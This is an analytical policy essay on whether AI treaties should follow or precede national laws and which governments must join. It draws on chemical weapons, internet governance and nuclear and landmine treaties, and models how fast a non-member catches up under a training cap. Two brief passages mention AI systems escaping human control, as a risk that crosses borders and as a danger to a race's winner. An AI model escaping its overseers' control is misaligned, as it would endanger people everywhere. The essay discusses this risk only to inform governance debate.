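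In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban chemical weapons and allow inspections at short notice. The next year Congress passed a law ordering the army to destroy the ageing stockpile, which the United States no longer wanted, by September 1994. The law also allowed production, under certain conditions, of new "binary" weapons, which mix two less dangerous chemicals on the way to the target. The United States could trade these new weapons away in negotiations.

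In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons, and his government accepted mandatory inspections. The United States still began producing binary weapons that December. On 1 June 1990 President Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to end production and cut each side's stockpile to 5,000 tons by 2002. The accord never entered into force, but signing it showed other governments that the two largest owners of chemical weapons were willing to disarm.

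In May 1991, Bush pledged that once a global convention entered into force, the United States would give up any use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and destroy its whole stockpile within ten years. He also dropped an American demand to keep 2% of the stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993.

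The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force, so neither superpower could block it. In November 1993, Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate, where it stalled. His administration called off a planned vote in September 1996 because it expected to lose. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997.

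The Senate now had a deadline. If the United States was still outside the convention when it took effect, the country would have no seat on the executive council and could supply no inspectors. After three years, its companies would also lose the right to trade certain chemicals with members. The American chemical industry, which had helped to work out the inspection rules, lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions attached. The United States and China both ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect. Russia followed in November.

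Congress didn't pass the law to carry out the convention until October 1998. The army destroyed the last of the declared stockpile in July 2023, almost 29 years after the deadline Congress set in 1985.

National decisions came first in this history, but most of them required governments to give up little. The United States promised to give up its whole stockpile only on condition that a convention entered into force. The entry-into-force rule probably mattered as much as the order of events, since it let other states set a deadline for the Senate. Ratification still came thirteen years after Bush's draft, even though armies had come to see little military value in chemical weapons. Governments expect a great deal from AI, so they will probably be harder to persuade.

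### How the United States gave up control of internet addresses

The internet's address system is the best-known case of national control coming before international control. The system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A single file at the top of the system, the root zone, lists domains such as .com and .br and the computers responsible for them. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, oversaw it for many years under contracts with the US government.

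In 1998 the US Commerce Department decided to hand the work to a new non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). It expected to withdraw by 2000, but instead kept a contract with ICANN and the right to approve every change to the root zone.

Other governments disliked that Washington could in principle delete another country's domain from the internet. At two UN summits on the information society, in 2003 and 2005, Brazil, China and others argued that governments should share control, and in 2005 the EU also asked for a new arrangement. The United States announced that it would keep its role. The 2005 summit left ICANN in place and created a forum for discussion. In December 2012, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty in Dubai. The United States and many of its allies rejected it, partly because they feared it would give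 governments more control over the internet.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the US position harder to defend. That October, the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for faster progress towards international control. In March 2014, the Commerce Department said it would give up its role if internet companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments could design a replacement together, but it ruled out one run by governments.

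The design took two years. Congress barred the department from spending money on the handover, Senator Ted Cruz campaigned against it, and four American states sued to stop it. On 30 September 2016 a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired that night.

The United States got most of what it wanted from this order. It gave up its control sixteen years later than planned, on terms it had set, without a treaty, and ICANN is still incorporated in California. It could make other countries wait because they all depended on the same root zone, and a country that set up a rival one risked cutting its users off from the rest of the internet. AI has no equivalent. The closest is probably the supply of advanced chips, but China already trains strong models despite American export controls. If the United States passed its own AI law and planned to bring China in later, China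 would have little reason to wait eighteen years or to accept American terms at the end.

### Signs that the order was wrong

If countries make their own laws first and develop them separately for too long, companies build their businesses around conflicting rules. In 2000 the EU began letting American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, mainly because American law gave intelligence agencies wide access to the data. By then thousands of companies relied on the transfers.

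AI rules are not yet in such direct conflict. The EU puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10^26, but a company can comply with both. Differences in how companies release their models could cause more trouble. Chinese laboratories have won many foreign users by publishing models for anyone to download. If a later treaty required developers to withdraw dangerous models, they would find it much harder to comply than American companies that keep their models on their own servers, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

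Another sign is that governments postpone their laws because their rivals have none. One case to examine is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has moved them to December 2027. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was attacking European digital rules.

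The delay also had a practical reason, which was that the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies needed to show that they complied. The EU kept the duties on general-purpose models, where competition with the United States is fiercest, and this is evidence against the idea that fear of rivals drove the whole decision. But European companies build few of these models, so Europe had little to lose by keeping those duties. Both reasons probably played a part. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the delayed duties again, fear of rivals will look like the main reason.

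Governments that start with a treaty too early usually sign it but never ratify it. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but put no new limits on developing ones in the same period. Clinton's negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December anyway. The United States signed it in 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. An AI treaty that limited American laboratories and left out Chinese ones would invite the same response from the Senate.

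### The American proposals of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrain the United States first. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI able to disempower humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a level the leading models passed in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

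*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, does include a plan for other countries. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the pause would start whether or not China agreed to anything. In the example, this means the United States would risk the payoff of 0 and rely on export controls to keep China from getting 4. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain also seeks to ban superintelligence, but a matching British law would do little to meet this objection, which is mostly about China.

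Amodei also starts with the United States but asks for much less restraint. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order: companies admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

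Amodei's framework includes a waiting period before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, whereas Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the example, since a company loses ground by waiting only if its competitors don't wait too. But under a US law, the whole country would be waiting alone, as Anthropic is now. If American models are about seven months ahead, as Finke estimates, two 90-day waits would use up most of the lead. The real loss would probably be smaller, because companies could do other work during the waits.

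*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as answering that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei asks Congress for three bills on chips. His answer implies that the leading country benefits on balance from restraint even if no other country joins it, which is plausible for short waits and less so for long ones. The argument is weaker on the international step, because Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. Chinese officials could see an offer of coordination on those terms much as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan.

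National rules may also be incompatible with a later treaty. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh reports that Amodei intends his principles for laws outside the United States too, and that he now prefers limits on what a model can do over limits on computing power. Capability limits address the danger more directly, but the treaties that Scher and colleagues and Finke envision limit the scale of training. If Congress based a law on capabilities alone, American negotiators might later have to start again with a different measure, so it would be sensible to require companies to record both capabilities and training scale.

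*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, starts at the international level. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says that companies and countries are both under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It does not ask for a slowdown, a treaty or a national law, and it does not name China.

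IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) argues that such measures would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Developing them commits neither government to restraints, so the work can start before Congress or China decides whether to accept any. It also makes a later conditional commitment more credible.

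The bill with the broadest support in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is a national one. LawAI describes it as the product of months of negotiation between Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had long sought a Democratic partner for a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan, the Democrat who joined him. Congress could use a bill like this to combine two of the orders. Risk assessments, outside testing and protection against theft are worth having even if no other country follows, so they could start at once. The same law could include long waiting periods or a cap on training that would take effect only when the president certified that China had adopted equivalent limits and that the United States could check them.

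## Deciding which governments have to be in

A law whose limits take effect only once other countries act has to specify which countries, and so does a treaty's rule for entry into force. The choice depends first on what each country can build.

### Who can build frontier AI

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The report counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. According to UN News's summary of the report (2026), American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

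China therefore produced about a third of the notable models with about a seventh of the computing power. This is probably partly because the panel counts computing power by where a cluster is located. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a Chinese company, the panel counts those chips under the rest of the world. Choosing treaty members by the computing power on their territory would therefore understate China's capability, and might bring in a host country that trains no models itself.

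Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the test and the month. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

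Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*, noting that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. By late November the worry was that Chinese models might fall behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. Seven months still looks like a fair central estimate, with a plausible range of four to nine. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss anything that either country's laboratories are keeping private.

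The UN panel gives no separate figure for Russia. Its share is part of the 10% that also covers the European Union, Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, so it is probably very small. In 2025 Yandex, one of the two main Russian developers, based a flagship model on weights that China's Alibaba had published. On capability alone, an agreement on frontier training could begin without Russia.

A few governments matter because of what their companies supply. The panel lists steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could help stop an outsider from getting the hardware to break a cap on frontier training, even though neither has a laboratory that could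 break the cap itself.

### What it costs to leave out a capable rival

Suppose the members of an agreement lead an outsider by *L* months, so the outsider would need *L* months to reach their current level. The members then slow to a fraction *s* of their former pace, while the outsider continues as before. Each month the outsider makes one month's worth of progress and the members make *s* of a month's worth, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months. The outsider catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

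If the members of an agreement have a seven-month lead and slow to half their former pace, a country outside the agreement that continues at that former pace will catch up in 7/0.5, or 14, months. If the members stop altogether, it will catch up in seven months.

| Lead at the start | Members stop (*s* = 0) | Members at half pace (*s* = 0.5) | Members at three-quarter pace (*s* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
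| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

A gentle slowdown keeps the members ahead for much longer than a halt, as the table shows, but it doesn't delay dangerous AI any longer. In 14 months at half pace, the members make seven months' normal progress, so the frontier is seven months late when the outsider catches up. After a complete halt of seven months, the frontier is also seven months late. The same holds for any value of *s*. Once the outsider has caught up, it sets the pace, and AI advances as it would have without the cap, but *L* months later. On these assumptions, a cap without China would delay any given level of AI by about seven months at most, however strict its terms.

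Scher and colleagues reach similar figures. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would take perhaps a couple of years. Adding China would make the delay about four times as long, a far larger gain than adding any other single country.

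The formula assumes that the outsider's pace doesn't depend on the members, but China's partly does. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. If the outsider slows to a fraction *r* of its former pace, it catches up after *L*/(*r* − *s*) months, or never if *r* is no larger than *s*. With a seven-month lead and members at half pace, an outsider at three-quarter pace needs 28 months, twice as long as before, and one at half pace never catches up. Moonshot's forecast would put *r* at around a half if each release brought as much progress as the last, though that isn't guaranteed.

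Several things could push *r* back up. Companies that are short of chips have a strong reason to use them more efficiently. In November another Chinese developer, Z.AI, released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs like models about three to four times as large. An outsider could also hire engineers whose projects the agreement had stopped. Companies are also increasingly using AI to do AI research, which is changing the pace of that research. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests this may be widening the American lead. If so, members who slow down give up a growing advantage, and an outsider that reaches the same level gets the same acceleration.

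The months just before the rival outside the agreement catches up might be the most dangerous. Hatz describes a 2022 model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. If the model is right, an agreement without the rival would delay dangerous AI a little while also creating a close race.

### Many members or demanding terms

If the rival has to be in, one option is to invite every other government as well. The usual objection is that the more governments take part, the less they will agree to do. In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group can avoid much of this loss by admitting members in stages, beginning with the states that want the most cooperation.

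For example, five states might prefer levels 8, 7, 4, 3 and 2 on the scale of AI regulation used earlier, where 10 is the strictest. If all five meet at the start and decide by majority, they settle on 4, the middle preference. If the first two start alone instead, they might agree on 7 and require a two-thirds majority to change it. The others then join one at a time, each once the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of complying with level 7. When all five are in, only three want a lower level, which is less than two thirds, so the level stays at 7. The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founders to 27 members, and each new member had to accept the existing law before it could join.

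Michael Gilligan objected in 2004, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes largely from assuming that all members must do the same thing. If each state can choose its own level, a group can combine commitments of 8, 7, 4, 3 and 2, and admitting a reluctant state doesn't require the keen ones to commit to less. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the UN eventually joined.

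Gilligan's point holds for AI wherever one state's weak commitment leaves the others' commitments worth keeping, as with rights, training for officials and most incident reporting. It doesn't hold for a cap on frontier training between rivals, because a government at level 8 would not stay there long while its main competitor was at level 2. The United States and China would need the same terms, or terms that their governments considered equally demanding. But a country with no large data centres could join with far lighter duties without making anyone worse off.

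A different problem with admitting states in stages is that it takes time. Britain joined the European Community 15 years after it began, and the wait did little harm to either side. In a frontier AI agreement that China would join later, the first stage can last only as long as the founding members keep their lead over China.

### The arguments over inclusion

Those who want China in from the start usually argue that the risk crosses borders. An AI system that escaped human control in Hangzhou would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in California. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in 2023 for much the same reason. Scher and colleagues design an agreement around this argument, with the United States and China as the first members of the executive council that governs it. The two countries would then bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access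 to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions where offers fail. The argument depends only on Chinese laboratories being able to build what the treaty forbids, not on anyone trusting or approving of China's government.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information during inspections, and would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They want few parties to have a say over the council's changes to the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly, but either of the two indispensable members could presumably block a change. Their cap on training is 10^24 operations, and better algorithms will make a model trained at that scale more capable each year. If the cap needed lowering and one government refused, the agreement would gradually become ineffective even if both sides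 complied.

Dario Amodei has made the best-known case for starting with democracies. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with a widening group of countries until even the adversaries were better off joining. Cullen O'Keefe made a similar proposal that year in "Chips for Peace". As Hatz describes it, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members.

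This approach has several strengths. The coalition's members include the home countries of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so it has a great deal to offer and to withhold. Governments with free newspapers and independent courts can also check on each other more easily. Finally, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom give a general reason to expect such a group to write more demanding rules than a conference of all governments would.

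The coalition must stay well ahead of its rivals to draw them in, but it must slow down to limit dangerous AI. If it slows down, it has about seven months before rivals catch up, or somewhat longer if its control over chips works. If it doesn't, the plan may still be a good way to win a race, but it isn't yet an agreement to limit AI. Hatz also reports an objection from Emery-Xu and colleagues that clubs of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime.

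Some people would rather have no treaty. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that limits would hold back the United States while its rivals cheated. They say that people don't agree on what an "aligned" AI is even within one country, so a global text would be vague, and that checking compliance would take deep access to models, data and code, which no government or company is likely to grant. They also argue that nations break their legal promises when their security or prosperity is at stake, so safety agreements will "never bind illiberal nations", which would use the time to catch up. They are happy for governments to talk about AI safety, but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits.

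Their first point is a good objection to a treaty about values but a weak one to a cap on computing operations, which inspectors can count without settling what "aligned" means. The argument about cheating is harder to dismiss. It is the prisoner's dilemma with a low chance of detection, where racing is the better choice for each side.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing is much worse than it looks. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before the rival gained a decisive advantage, even at some risk of nuclear war. The winner could also lose control of its own system. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that's right, *r* is lower than assumed in the simple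 formula, and the United States gives up less by holding back. An American sprint, however, might give China a reason to race.

But even if a race is dangerous, an available treaty may not be safer, because one side might break it in secret. The two articles disagree more about whether the United States would catch a violation in time than about treaties in general, and political arguments alone can't settle that question.

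The last position is that every government should be in. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI wrote in 2024 that AI governance "must also span the globe to be effective", a claim McBride and Thierer quote and dispute. The scientific panel's 2026 report finds that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. It also finds that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, and that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. It seems unfair for two governments to decide how much risk those countries should bear. A practical argument would probably persuade the great powers more. A developer that wants to escape a limit will look for a country outside the agreement, and a government that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to turn the developer away.

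However, nearly 200 governments rarely agree on anything demanding, least of all by consensus. But a state can be a member without having a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 member states, but a board of 35 does much of the governing. The board chooses 13 of its members from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 to represent every region. An AI agreement with a similar board would give Kenya or Brazil a turn on the board without letting either block a lower cap.

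### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to include a rival in the control of a dangerous technology failed within months. In March 1946, a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. President Truman picked Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its UN veto to escape punishment for a violation, and took the plan to the UN's new atomic energy commission in June.

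The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls afterwards. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two more bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it could not go into effect without Soviet consent.

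Inviting the Soviet Union wasn't enough. Its suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance had some basis, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage, and even afterwards American scientists would have been the only ones who had built any. An AI treaty that froze training at today's levels would have a milder form of the same flaw, because it would preserve a seven-month American lead.

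The case does little to support opponents of treaties either. Without an agreement, the American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. Spies helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, the key ideas of AI would leak and rival teams would be close behind.

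### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two decades later the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, jointly drafted what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. They presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it.

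The treaty gives its members different duties, as Gilligan's argument would suggest. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but had to promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members had to go without nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Five states qualified to keep their weapons, but two of them, China and France, at first refused to join. China's government attacked the treaty as a tool of the superpowers. Both countries joined in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

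Supporters of admission in stages can fairly count the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success. The founders didn't weaken the text to get China to join, and China eventually joined without changes to it. Almost every state is now a party, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But China's early absence did harm. By most accounts, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, when no treaty forbade it to, and Pakistan tested its own nuclear weapons in 1998.

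In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed mainly to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They gave up very little themselves, and both kept enormous arsenals. The closest equivalent in AI would be an American and Chinese agreement to keep the most dangerous models and the largest clusters out of everyone else's hands. That should be easier to reach than a cap on their own laboratories, and the treaty's history is much better evidence for it than for a cap. The agreement would also annoy many of the 118 countries already outside the discussion.

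### The landmine ban

The treaty against anti-personnel mines shows how much governments can achieve without the great powers. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum that now deals with autonomous weapons, agreed on limited restrictions that left the mines legal. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

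The delegates who finished the mine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997 could adopt it by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block it. They rejected an American request for an exception for mines in Korea, and the United States stayed out. Russia and China also stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999, after 40 of them had ratified it. More than 160 states eventually joined.

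The mine ban treaty helped reduce recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although clearance work and the end of several wars contributed too. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost disappeared, and even the United States, which never joined the treaty, hardly used them for two decades. None of this required Russia's consent, because a farmer in Mozambique is safer without mines nearby even if the Russian army keeps its stockpile.

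The landmine ban weakened when members began to fear Russia, which had never joined. Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine after its invasion in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26, saying that they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia used freely. It took more than 25 years for Russia's absence to matter this much. Under a cap on frontier AI that left out China, the United States would have to decide within months whether to stay in.

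### Whom a treaty should name

For a cap on frontier training, the rule for entry into force should require ratification by the United States and China and no other named state. A longer list could keep the treaty from taking effect, as has happened with the nuclear test ban. Other countries could join at any time, on terms that matched what they could build. If Scher and colleagues are right that the next developer is a couple of years behind those two countries, most of the others would have about that long to join. Most of the countries with the best chance of producing such a developer are American allies, so the United States would have to do much of the persuading. Russia could also join at this stage.

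Democracies that want common rules on rights, training for officials or incident reporting can write them first and let other countries join later, as the landmine campaigners did.

Of the suppliers, Taiwan is the hardest to include. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could sign alongside the two main parties, but China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and won't sign a treaty that lists it as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, a month after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", and a treaty that tracked the sale of advanced chips could admit it under the same name.

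## How AI bodies have chosen their members so far

Since 2020, governments have set up several international AI bodies and signed a series of declarations, choosing the participants in very different ways. These arrangements show which governments were willing to take part together, who objected, and how much the members then agreed on. They are only indirect evidence of how a cap on training would fare, because none of them limits the development of frontier AI.

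### The Global Partnership on AI and the safety institutes

Canada and France designed the Global Partnership on AI as a place for experts to advise governments. The first Trump administration stayed out at first because it feared heavy regulation. It joined in May 2020, presenting the group as a way for democracies to counter China. The partnership started that June with 14 countries and the European Union. Members had to endorse the OECD's principles on AI, which include respect for human rights and democratic values.

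That test is easy to pass on paper. In 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles taken from the OECD's, including democratic values. China and Russia did not become members, though India and Singapore, which V-Dem now classes as electoral autocracies, were founders. The existing members decided whom to admit, and countering China was one of their reasons for meeting.

The partnership's experts wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but governments did not have to act on them. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI, which brought it to 44 members. Three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, later helped found WAICO. India stayed out, as Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026) notes.

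The network of AI safety institutes is narrower and more technical. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the EU launched the network in San Francisco. China was not among them, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

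In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 model, partly to find out whether different institutes would get comparable results. This work is useful groundwork for a treaty, because governments that can't reproduce each other's tests will argue about alleged violations. But the network can't require a company to submit a model or a government to act on a result. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* also points to a shortage of officials with expertise in AI safety. The G7, the UN, the OECD and others all compete for their time, so the network needs to explain what it adds.

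American politics has affected the network too. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, and that December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is the first treaty with binding duties on AI. All 46 members helped draft it, along with the EU and 11 non-member countries. The newsletter Data Phoenix lists the 11 as Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, the United States, Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay.

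Russia narrowly missed the negotiations. It joined the Council in 1996 and was still a member when a preparatory committee studied the idea of a treaty between 2019 and 2021. The Council expelled it on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the drafting committee first met in April. The reason was the war, not Russia's political system; Hungary and Türkiye, which V-Dem classifies as autocracies, are still members.

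With Russia gone and China never involved, the hardest arguments were between democracies. American negotiators, with some support from Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted the convention to bind only public bodies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well. Under the compromise, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's rules or by taking other suitable measures, and it must declare which it has chosen.

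The other dispute was over national security. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor warned that the draft was becoming a missed opportunity.

The convention opened for signature that September. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the EU's AI Act was going global, according to Eunews. This was an overstatement, because the convention contains principles and leaves most of the detailed rules to each party.

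The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories by late October 2026. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Only the EU has ratified the convention, in May (Council of Europe, 2026). BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts as one, and it doesn't count towards the three because the EU isn't a Council member. The convention still needs four more ratifications, including three from Council members, but no state has ratified it since it opened for signature two years ago.

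The database also shows that few governments have decided how to deal with private companies under the convention. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's rules to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU, the most committed party, will apply them mainly through the AI Act, but it has postponed part of the act and so delayed some of what it promised.

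A country that didn't help negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention needs an invitation to join. The Council of Europe can issue one only after the convention is in force and only if every party agrees, so Ukraine alone could keep Russia out once it had ratified. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, describes the convention as open to any country, which is true only in this limited sense. The preamble, in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), refers to extending cooperation to states that "share the same values".

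### The AI summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China's government to the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He said that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that China used AI for state control and could not be trusted to keep to anything agreed there.

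Sunak compromised by holding a smaller meeting on the second day. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised cooperation in understanding the risks. On the second day, the EU and ten countries, not including China, met AI companies and backed government testing of new models before release.

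Britain did not invite Russia. Sunak invited China because of its capability in AI, and Russia has little, so he could leave Russia out without contradicting himself. Ukraine attended, which would have made a Russian delegation awkward in any case.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration from ten countries and the EU and a longer statement from ministers. In the ministers' statement, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out at what level a model's risks would become severe enough to need action. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, though one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in promising to publish safety frameworks. The governments were supposed to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris, but adopted none there.

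At the Paris summit in February 2025, a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI drew 61 signatories, including China and India. Britain and the United States, which had led the work on safety institutes, refused to sign. Britain said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. In his speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation and warned governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Russia signed none of the declarations from the first three summits.

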